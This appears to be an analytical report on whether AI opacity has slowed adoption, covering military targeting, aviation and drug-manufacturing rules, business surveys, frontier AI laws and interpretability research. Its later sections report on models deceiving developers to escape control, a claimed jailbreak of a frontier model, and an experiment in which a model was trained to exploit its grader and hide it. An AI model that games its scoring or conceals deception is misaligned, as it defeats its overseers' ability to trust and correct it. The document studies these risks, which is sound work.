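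Weapons that attack only targets chosen by a human operator do not need this special approval. The GDPR similarly applies its strictest rules only when no human is meaningfully involved. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that human involvement is a weak reason to relax the rules, because an operator who accepts nearly every suggestion provides little protection against a bad one.

The military has used neural networks to find objects in drone footage since 2017, under a programme called Project Maven. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that such software had helped identify targets for air strikes in the Middle East that month, with people checking its output. The software was used in combat even though its workings were opaque. By her account, Central Command also tried software that recommended weapons and plans of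 attack, but held it back because it often did worse than people.

Maven is only one programme, and outsiders cannot count how many systems the military has refused. The department does not publish the results of its reviews of autonomous weapons. Test reports on weapons are often classified, and a contractor that loses a competition has little reason to publicise why. A unit might also receive a tool and never use it. The lack of public refusals is therefore weak evidence, and classification makes it weaker than it was for banks.

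Officials continued to call explanations essential after the programme ended. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) repeats DARPA's original premise almost word for word. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using models that do not behave exactly as intended.

DARPA is still funding research on explainable AI, but it is looking for a different kind of evidence. For a new programme called CLARA, it asked for systems that support their conclusions with automated logic proofs built from vetted components. A prospective applicant asked whether such proofs would be enough to show "strong explainability to humans", or whether teams should plan studies with human participants. DARPA (2026) replied that it did not expect teams other than its independent evaluators to need approval for such studies.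 A proof can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but some Charles River participants understood a correct explanation and still rejected it, which is a reason to test proofs on users too.

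## Aircraft and drug manufacturing: rules that exclude some learned models

An aircraft maker has to satisfy a certification authority before it sells anything, whereas a military unit can try out an AI tool and stop using it if it disappoints. The usual standard of proof for aircraft software rests on the assumption that people wrote its logic. The EU is drafting a rule for drug factories that would exclude some kinds of AI from critical work. Rules like these could stop companies from even proposing a learned model.

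### Tracing every line of code

Aircraft makers usually show that their software is safe by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and that American and European authorities accept. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software has to meet 26.

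Engineers first break down what the software must do into smaller and smaller requirements, until a programmer can turn each one into code. Suppose a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can find the code that checks the height and the wheels, and trace it back to that requirement. At level A, testers must also show that each condition affects the result by itself. Here that takes three tests, one to show that the warning sounds when the aircraft is low with its wheels up, and two to show that it stays silent if they change only the height or only the wheels. Engineers must justify or remove any code that no requirement accounts for, because it might do something nobody intended.

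A neural network passes these checks too easily. A network like the lender's needs only a few lines of code to multiply, add and apply a curve, and a single test input executes every line. But the network's behaviour comes from its 12,601 weights, and no engineer could write a requirement that explains why one of them should be 0.37 rather than 0.52. Engineers can therefore test all the code and learn almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input.

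Opacity is part of the obstacle, because traceability is a form of explanation for engineers. If an algorithm learned a decision tree with a dozen branches, engineers could examine each branch, adopt it as a requirement and trace the code to it. An interpretable model could therefore fit the existing standard if it performed well enough. But aircraft makers want machine learning for jobs such as finding a runway in a camera image, and no known tree that small can do this reliably.

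### Explaining a model and bounding its errors

An explanation gives the reasons for a model's output. An error bound is a limit on how often, or how badly, the model can go wrong in the conditions where people will use it. A model can have either one without the other. For example, a pilot might fully understand a one-line formula for landing distance but not know how inaccurate it is on an icy runway.

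Testing can bound the errors of an opaque model, but the amount of testing depends on how rare the errors must be. If a system has a probability p of failing in any hour, its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has a probability p of failing in any given hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Testers therefore need about 300 hours without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 hours. Authorities expect a catastrophic failure in large airliners less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing for that would take about 3 billion hours, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

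Patient trials, which London favours, can measure the error rates that matter in most of medicine. In aviation, testing alone cannot provide enough evidence that the most critical functions are safe, even for ordinary software. DO-178C therefore relies on disciplined development and review, and much of that evidence is unavailable for a model that engineers cannot trace.

A mathematical proof can sometimes put limits on a model's errors without anyone understanding why the model gives the outputs it does. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University examined 45 small neural networks that researchers had developed for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Each network took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Every unit in these networks is either on or off for a given input, so a program could work through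 the possible combinations and rule out most of them early. It proved that 42 of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead within a certain range. For another safety rule, it found an input for which a network gave the wrong advice.

This method works only if someone can state the rule in terms of the inputs. That can be done with distances and speeds, but nobody can define mathematically which possible camera images contain a runway.

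Authorities have accepted logic that people cannot readily follow. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, designers specified how aircraft move and how undesirable a collision or a needless alarm would be. A computer then calculated the best advice for a vast number of situations and stored it in tables. The designers tested the tables in simulated encounters, and RTCA published a standard for the system in 2018. No pilot could read the tables as a set of reasons, but the tables are fixed, and engineers can trace them, unlike a neural network's weights, to the calculation that produced them.

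### Europe's alternative for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute for traceability called learning assurance, which it treats separately from explainability. Developers of a runway detector, for example, would first define its operating conditions, such as the types of runway, weather and light. They would collect data that covers those conditions, train the model, and use separate data to show that it works on new images and despite small disturbances. They would then check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA describes the aim as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions.

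EASA's explainability objectives serve two groups, and don't require anyone to follow a neural network's calculations in full. Engineers and accident investigators need enough recorded information to work out how an output arose. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can use in time, which may be just a box around another aircraft on a screen and a warning when the camera's view is poor.

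EASA also classifies AI by its authority. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 acts with little or no human supervision. The agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that how much assurance a system needs also depends on how much it affects safety, as with conventional software.

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace, the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and the consultation lasted three months. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they apply to both supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled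 data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft and air traffic control.

No authority appears to have certified a neural network for a function whose failure could bring down an airliner. The US avionics maker Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean have sought approval for PilotEye, which uses neural networks to spot other aircraft in camera images and leaves the pilot to act, but they do not appear to have received it yet. Automation itself can be certified. In 2020 US authorities certified Garmin's Autoland, which uses conventional software to land a small aircraft if the pilot collapses.

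Opacity explains part of the delay under the attribution test, because an equally accurate interpretable model could use the existing standard, while a neural network has to wait for a new one or agree special terms with the authority. But even with a perfect explanation of how a runway detector works, the company would not know how often it fails in fog, so it would still need much of the evidence that learning assurance requires.

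### The draft rule for drug factories

Drug makers that supply the EU must follow its rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), including those on hygiene, record-keeping and computer systems. In EMA's *Concept Paper on the revision of Annex 11* (2022), inspectors noted that companies were already introducing machine learning into critical work. They wanted new guidance to focus on the test data and results rather than on how companies chose and trained their models. This emphasis is closer to London's view than to DO-178C.

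The guidance became PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that are both static (they do not learn while in service) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). It would exclude generative AI and large language models from these uses, but companies could use them for other work if qualified staff checked the results.

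An ordinary neural network can meet both conditions. Drug makers already use such networks to inspect containers of injectable drugs for defects. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the industry's international federation, IFPMA, explains that conventional inspection software often rejects good products and that deep learning can reduce this waste.

To use a network to detect cracked vials, a company would have to show that the network performs at least as well as the process it replaces. The test data must be independent of the training data and large enough for each relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect. By the same arithmetic as for flight hours, showing that the network misses fewer than 1 in 100 cracked vials requires testing it on about 300 of them without a miss, which a factory can do. Nobody has to understand the whole network, as with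 the FDA's clearance of medical devices.

The draft requires explanations only during testing, for the people checking the model rather than for operators on the production line. The system must record which features contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable, and someone must review those features before the company approves the test results. If the heat maps showed that the network was rejecting vials because of a reflection from the conveyor belt, the reviewer could send the network back despite a good test score.

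The invented systems below show how the draft would treat different models in critical uses:

| System | Can people follow it? | Would the draft admit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed neural network that rejects cracked vials | Only partly, through heat maps | Yes, if it passes the tests |
| A two-variable formula that updates its numbers after every batch | Yes | No, because it changes during use |
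| A short list of learned rules that settles close cases at random | Yes | No, because its outputs can vary |
| A language model that sets limits for a production process | No | No, because the draft excludes language models |

The draft would therefore exclude some fully interpretable models and allow an opaque one. It is mainly meant to ensure that test results still apply when the factory uses the model. Regulators have publicly expressed similar priorities. In *Innovating Regulation*, Potter describes an April 2026 panel where Marcel Hoefnagel, a Dutch assessor, said reviewers must understand an AI's purpose, its performance and how the company manages changes over time.

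The exclusion of language models has several causes. A company can make a language model always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness, but the draft would still exclude it. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, identifies four other problems:

- The company cannot prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
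- The model's account of its own reasoning may not match what it computed.
- The model can assign a high probability to a false statement, so its confidence is a poor guide to when it should answer "undecided".
- An outside supplier can change the model after the company has tested it.

A perfect explanation would solve the second problem and might help with the first and third. It would not stop a supplier from changing the model or make random outputs repeatable. Opacity is one of the objections to language models, but the draft's rules would exclude them even if they were fully explainable.

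### Industry's objections and the unfinished text

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) wanted the EMA to allow adaptive, probabilistic and generative models in critical uses if companies evaluated them rigorously and justified the risks. ISPE (2025) also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, warning that companies unsure what "critical" meant might delay or drop AI projects. It proposed changes to many clauses, but none to those requiring companies to record and review the features behind a model's decisions. IFPMA did question the need for explanations, suggesting that it may be enough to understand what an output means in context, without knowing why the model produced it.

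Another objection is that people are not deterministic either. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, asks whether regulators apply the same standard to AI as to people. Drapeau points out that drug factories have always managed variable human judgement through training, procedures and checks. This is a good answer to the worry about random outputs but a weaker one to the worry about suppliers, because a supplier may alter a model without the factory knowing, whereas a factory knows when it has hired a new inspector.

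EMA (2026) reported in February that it had received about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish a final version by the end of the year. In June and July it held a workshop on whether safeguards could make generative and adaptive models acceptable in critical uses. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include how reliably safeguards catch invented data, how to validate a model that keeps changing, and whether these models should remain barred from some decisions whatever the safeguards. None concerns how to explain a model's output.

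No final text appears to have come out by early December 2026, and PIC/S news published up to 12 November did not mention one. The exclusion is therefore still a proposal, and the EMA may soften it. It may already have discouraged some projects, but inspectors cannot yet enforce it.

Existing rules apply to companies that use generative AI carelessly. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI to write product specifications and master production records, which set out how to make each batch. The FDA objected that the company's quality staff had not reviewed these documents adequately. The staff could have checked them against the product and the process without knowing how the AI had written them.

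## Whether opacity slowed adoption across the economy

If a drug factory abandons a neural network for inspecting vials because of the draft EU rule, no court judgment or warning letter will record the decision. A survey might, because governments regularly ask businesses why they do not use AI. If opacity had kept AI out of much of the economy, many businesses should give it as a reason.

### What businesses say holds them back

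Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms that have considered AI but do not use it why they decided against it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), gives the 2025 results. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks only businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months. Its question, "Why does this business not plan to use Artificial Intelligence (AI)", is quoted in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. For *AI Adoption Research*, a study by Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, interviewers phoned 3,500 businesses and asked all of them, including AI users, what was preventing them from adopting AI or had prevented them in the past.

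| Survey | Who answered | Common answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | Firms with ten or more employees that considered AI but do not use it | Lack of expertise 70%, unclear legal consequences 54%, data protection 53%, not useful 18% |
| US, November 2025 to February 2026 | Businesses with no plans to use AI | Not applicable to the business 62% |
| UK, February to May 2025 | All businesses with five or more employees | No use identified 71%, limited skills 60%, unclear regulation 28%, ethical concerns 22% |

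The US figure comes from Poets & Quants (2026). Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that about 22% of the state's businesses without plans to use AI cited a lack of knowledge, 22% cited privacy or security, and 7% cited cost. Answers in North Carolina closely track the national ones. Two years earlier, Bonney, Breaux and Buffington (2024) reported that 81% of US businesses without plans called AI not applicable. As more businesses find a use for AI, other obstacles may start to matter more.

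Opacity is missing from these results partly because it was not an answer option. The EU and UK lists omit it, as do the *Proposed Supplement Questions* for the first US round in 2023, although those questions did include laws and regulations. A manager who distrusted an opaque model might have chosen legal uncertainty or ethical concerns instead.

Even so, those answers suggest that opacity could have deterred only a limited share of firms. The EU percentages cover only the 11% of firms that had considered AI without using it, so the 54% who cited unclear legal consequences make up about 6% of all firms. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that only about 3.4% of medium-sized and large EU firms cited ethical considerations. In the UK, 80% of the businesses with ethical concerns called them a significant barrier, the highest figure for any barrier.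 Those businesses were about 18% of all businesses, while 44% called the lack of a use for AI a significant barrier. When interviewers asked what the ethical concerns were, businesses talked about job losses and biased hiring.

Naming a worry in a survey question makes people more likely to report it. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked small businesses directly about regulation, 65% said they were concerned that changing technology rules would harm their operations, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025).

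In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in early 2024, 40% of respondents considered explainability a key risk of generative AI, but only 17% said their organisations were working to reduce it. IT Brief UK reported that explainability was still among the most frequently cited risks in 2025. McKinsey's latest survey, from May and June 2026, had 1,719 participants, and 89% said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) again lists explainability among the risks that organisations are trying to reduce, but the reason it gives for organisations limiting their use of AI is running costs, which affected one in five.

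The 2024 figures suggest that many organisations saw opacity as a problem but used AI anyway. They do not show which uses those organisations had in mind. A company worried about explainability might have avoided AI in lending for that reason, and so had no opaque lending system to fix.

### Generative AI spread anyway

In 2016 the debate was about models that score loans or flag fraud. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, about 14 million times as many as the lender's network. The Shapley calculation is also harder to apply to a model that reads and writes thousands of words than to one that turns 23 inputs into a score. If people generally refused to use models they could not explain, generative AI should have spread slowly.

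AI use spread quickly. The share of UK businesses with ten or more employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, according to the ONS, Britain's statistical office. Most of these businesses probably use generative tools, since 85% of the AI users in DSIT's survey had software that processes or writes text. In the EU, the share rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). In the US, it rose from 18% last winter to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the news site TechInformed.

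Surveys of executives produce much higher figures than the Census Bureau's 18%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The Census Bureau's figure counts every business equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that weighting by employees raises it to 32%. The Federal Reserve (2026) also attributes the differences between surveys to how they phrase the question and to respondents giving answers that make them look good.

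About 34% of US finance and insurance businesses, which are heavily regulated, used AI in the first months of 2026, compared with 20% of all businesses, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Rules on explanation also cannot account for the differences within Europe, because the GDPR applies equally in Denmark, where 42% of firms use AI, and in Romania, where 5% do. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes Europe's lag behind the US more to scarce capital and skills than to regulation.

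### Low stakes and human checks

Amodei's claim was about high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, but most generative AI is used for other things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that US businesses with AI most often use it for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%), and IT (41%). Where employees use generative AI, the most common task by far is writing or editing. Two-thirds of the businesses using AI use it only to help with tasks that employees already do.

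People usually check the results as well. In DSIT's survey, 67% of businesses using AI said its output got significant input or checking from staff, and only 2% said it got none. Checking can replace an explanation when the output is easy to judge, as a bad slogan is for a marketing manager. A judge cannot tell by looking at a risk score whether the defendant will be arrested again. The checks may also be less thorough than the figures suggest. Only a few of the businesses interviewed afterwards had a set procedure, and most left the checking to whoever had used the tool.

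These surveys group together uses with very different stakes. Among large UK businesses that use AI or plan to, 53% named human resources as an area for it. Some may be using it to write job adverts and others to rank applicants, and only ranking applicants would test whether opacity keeps AI out of serious decisions. The spread of generative AI therefore shows that opacity doesn't stop adoption in general, but it is weak evidence about the uses people worried about in 2016.

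### Simple models for decisions about people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on their earlier list of about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions based on those predictions. The list includes predictions of crime, child maltreatment and insurance risk. Most of the models were simple and interpretable, usually a form of regression with a small set of hand-picked inputs. More complex methods were rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no transformers.

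This is better evidence for Amodei's view than any of the surveys, because it concerns high-stakes decisions and records what organisations used rather than what they said. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because developers struggle to anticipate everything that could go wrong in use when a model is complex and hard to understand. They add that regulators often enforce caution, citing the FDA and the EU's AI Act.

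Their main example is Epic's sepsis tool, which performed badly at the University of Michigan. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This helped the tool identify sepsis patients in old records, because doctors had prescribed the antibiotics to treat sepsis. But on the ward, a prediction that relies on the prescription comes only after the doctor already suspects sepsis.

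The example fits their argument poorly. The tool was closer to the scorecard than to a neural network, and a doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have objected immediately. Secrecy prevented this, and hospitals bought the tool anyway, so the example shows too little caution.

Organisations may also prefer simple models because complex ones add little accuracy. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of a contest in which 160 teams used detailed data on thousands of American families to predict outcomes such as a teenager's grades and whether the family would be evicted. Many teams used machine learning, but the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. A welfare agency that knew this would have little reason to buy a neural network, even one it could explain perfectly.

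Neural networks read X-rays much better than simple models do, and companies have brought hundreds of opaque medical imaging products to market. Lending is an intermediate case. Complex models predict default modestly better than scorecards, and some lenders have switched to them, including Affirm, whose transformer is the kind of model that Narayanan and Kapoor could not find. Organisations seem to accept opacity when the gain in accuracy is large enough. Opacity probably does matter when the gain is small, because even a modest amount of work to explain and validate a complex model can then outweigh the benefit.

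### Why asking firms cannot settle the question

The EU and US surveys ask about obstacles only when a business does not use AI or has no plans to. Suppose every large bank in a country rejected a neural network for mortgages because nobody could explain it, but gave its staff a chatbot for writing emails. The US survey would count these banks as AI users and never ask them about obstacles. The EU question excludes the financial sector.

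Businesses that try to adopt AI are also the most likely to notice the obstacles. Denmark has the EU's highest rate of AI use, and its medium-sized firms are also the most likely to cite a lack of expertise, at 15%. More Danish firms have probably considered AI seriously enough to find out what they lack. Many firms can therefore cite an obstacle even if few gave up on AI because of it.

Managers may also not give interviewers their real reasons. They may say that the law was unclear when the problem was actually a disappointing trial or a lack of money. Or they might blame poor data for dropping a model that the legal department could not explain, so the bias could run in either direction. A paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis gives some reason to distrust stated motives. According to TechInformed, the paper compared early adopters' reasons for using AI with later results in their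 industries and found that the two did not consistently match.

### A study that could measure the effect

A better study would compare what similar businesses do when a rule applies to only some of them, or when regulators withdraw it. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, so a researcher could compare banks just below and just above that threshold.

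Suppose that banks with $20 billion to $30 billion used complex models for 10% of their lending decisions before the change and 18% two years later. Over the same period, banks with $30 billion to $40 billion went from 12% to 15%. The estimated effect of being below the line is

(18 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 5 percentage points

Subtracting the larger banks' increase removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as better software or falling prices. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform, which is more believable if they had moved together in the years before 2026. It would also understate the reform's full effect, because the new guidance is more flexible for the larger banks too.

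The 5 points would still not isolate the effect of opacity, since smaller banks also escaped some documentation and testing that had applied to every model. The researcher could separate the two effects by also counting new scorecards. If paperwork had been the obstacle, the smaller banks should introduce more scorecards too, whereas if opacity had been the obstacle, the increase should be mostly in complex models.

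Data on how often opacity stopped a project would be hard to get. Banks keep inventories of their models, but these are confidential and may omit a project that a manager dropped after one meeting. Regulators could ask banks to record each proposal, the type of model, the decision and the reason for it.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a duty to explain on AI adoption, though two have come fairly close. In one, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Benjamin Larsen, Yong Suk Lee and Michael Webb asked more than a thousand US managers about their plans, after showing some of them, chosen at random, information about proposed AI regulation. Those who had read about regulation attached more importance to transparency and other ethical issues but were less inclined to adopt AI. Because the researchers compared groups, they did not have to rely on managers' own accounts of what put them off.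 But they measured intentions rather than actual adoption, and the regulations covered much more than explanation. A new experiment could describe the same AI system to every manager and vary only whether anyone could explain its decisions.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave, while launches of new apps fell by about half. App developers were mostly dealing with the regulation's rules on collecting personal data, so the study is not evidence about the demand for explanations. It shows that a law can prevent many projects without any regulator refusing one, and that researchers can detect the loss where launches are public, but nobody publishes a comparable list of the models that banks, hospitals and welfare offices start using.

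## Interpretability requirements for frontier models: what the record predicts

Frontier models are easier to count than the models that banks and hospitals use, because a handful of companies build them and announce each release. Outsiders would probably notice if a law kept one off the market because nobody could explain it. None of the main frontier AI laws bars a model for that reason. An interpretability mandate would be a new legal duty to show some understanding of a model's internal workings or reasoning before or during its use. The older demands for explanation are the best available guide to how companies and officials would respond to such a mandate.

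### What the law asks now

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Most also call for them to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can do all of this without knowing how its model produces its outputs.

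The table covers four of these texts and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Text | Status | Main duties | Closest it comes to a duty to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents | Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape control |
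| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Developers must consider the risk of losing control of a model |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Approved in 2026 | Much the same, plus outside evaluation | Outside evaluators check the developer's compliance |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce risks, usually bring in outside evaluators, report incidents | Readable chains of thought appear as one example of a safety measure |
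| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Publish a framework, pass a yearly audit, report incidents | The same duty to report deception as in California |

The FRONTIER Act's provision on deception comes closest to a demand for interpretability. A developer would have to report within 72 hours that a model had used deceptive techniques to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happened outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. But the bill would not require the developer to look inside the model for deception, so a company with good interpretability tools might have more to report than one with none.

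The bill could also make interpretability necessary without explicitly requiring it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier would propose its own methods and could lose its licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. If interpretability became the best way to detect a dangerous model, verifiers would have to use it.

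The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, which would probably rule out a state interpretability mandate. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the bill as bipartisan. In August, a Democratic lawmaker wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

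Strict provisions in frontier AI bills have rarely survived. An early version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models, but the final text does not. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that required developers to be able to shut a model down, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived that requirement. Legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, then removed the requirement. An interpretability mandate would face the same opposition from industry, and its supporters would also have to define compliance. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan avoids that problem by treating interpretability as research to invest in.

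### Why US authorities held back models in 2026

The US government restricted access to two frontier models in 2026 without using any of these laws. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, to use Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

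The reason, according to an administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), was that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get round the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood the jailbreak to be a request that the model read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

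Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that officials feared misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department later lifted its curbs on both models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

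OpenAI had a similar experience in June, when it delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials approved access customer by customer because of security concerns. According to Fortune (2026), the model had not crossed the "critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety rules. When the restrictions ended in July, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had not given OpenAI clearance because the company had never needed any. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did reach the threshold, and OpenAI itself slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios (*Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026).

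Opacity was not the stated reason in any of these cases. Under the attribution test, a perfect explanation of how Mythos finds software flaws would not have reassured the Commerce Department, because the model could still have found them. But opacity may have mattered indirectly. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that developers can discover jailbreaks only by trial and error, and that seeing inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. A developer who could do this might have avoided the June order, but it would have had to change the model, because an explanation alone would not have been enough.

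The government acted on one reported weakness without a public standard. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies therefore had no published rule on explanations or tests.

### Amodei's move from disclosure to binding tests

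Amodei has argued for interpretability more prominently than any other head of an AI company. He hopes it will eventually work like a brain scan, revealing whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power. But he opposed mandating interpretability in the same 2025 essay in which he called opacity a legal blocker. He thought the practice was too undeveloped, and that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred requiring companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

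In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that disclosure was no longer enough, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size for four dangers:

- helping with cyberattacks
- helping to make biological weapons
- escaping human control
- automating AI research in ways that speed up the other three

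The government could then block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. His requirements do not include interpretability. A developer could submit interpretability evidence about the third danger, but it could also rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

Amodei models the new regime on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because the usual aviation standard requires traceable code as well as tests, and no neural network meets it. An AI agency that copied aviation rules faithfully could not approve any frontier model. Amodei keeps the testing and the power to ground an aircraft, but leaves out the part of aviation safety that depends on understanding the design.

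### What interpretability tools can certify

Amodei's brain scan would rely on mechanistic interpretability, research into how a neural network computes its outputs. Studying a network one unit at a time is difficult because most units respond to many unrelated words and ideas. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept across many units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of software that tries to separate the concepts again. At a chosen point in the model, it takes the list of numbers x that the model has computed and approximates it as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

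x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that pattern at this moment. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises the use of many features at once, much as Rudin's rule-finding program penalises long lists. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. One of Anthropic's features stood for hedging or hesitating. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's behaviour changes.

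Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so those features would be about 3% of the total. The features also only approximate the model's internal activity, and nobody knows what the unexplained remainder contains.

These tools can still find a fault that someone has hidden on purpose. In an experiment published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, one group trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four other teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools, but they also searched the training data, so it is unclear how much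 the tools contributed.

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability can certify a model as safe. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that researchers who find no sign of deception cannot tell whether there is none or their tools missed it. He considers tests of a model's behaviour unreliable too, so he wants developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. His team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method, a small classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

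An invented calculation shows why certification is harder than detection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal. A scan detects 95% of such goals and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless models. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6%

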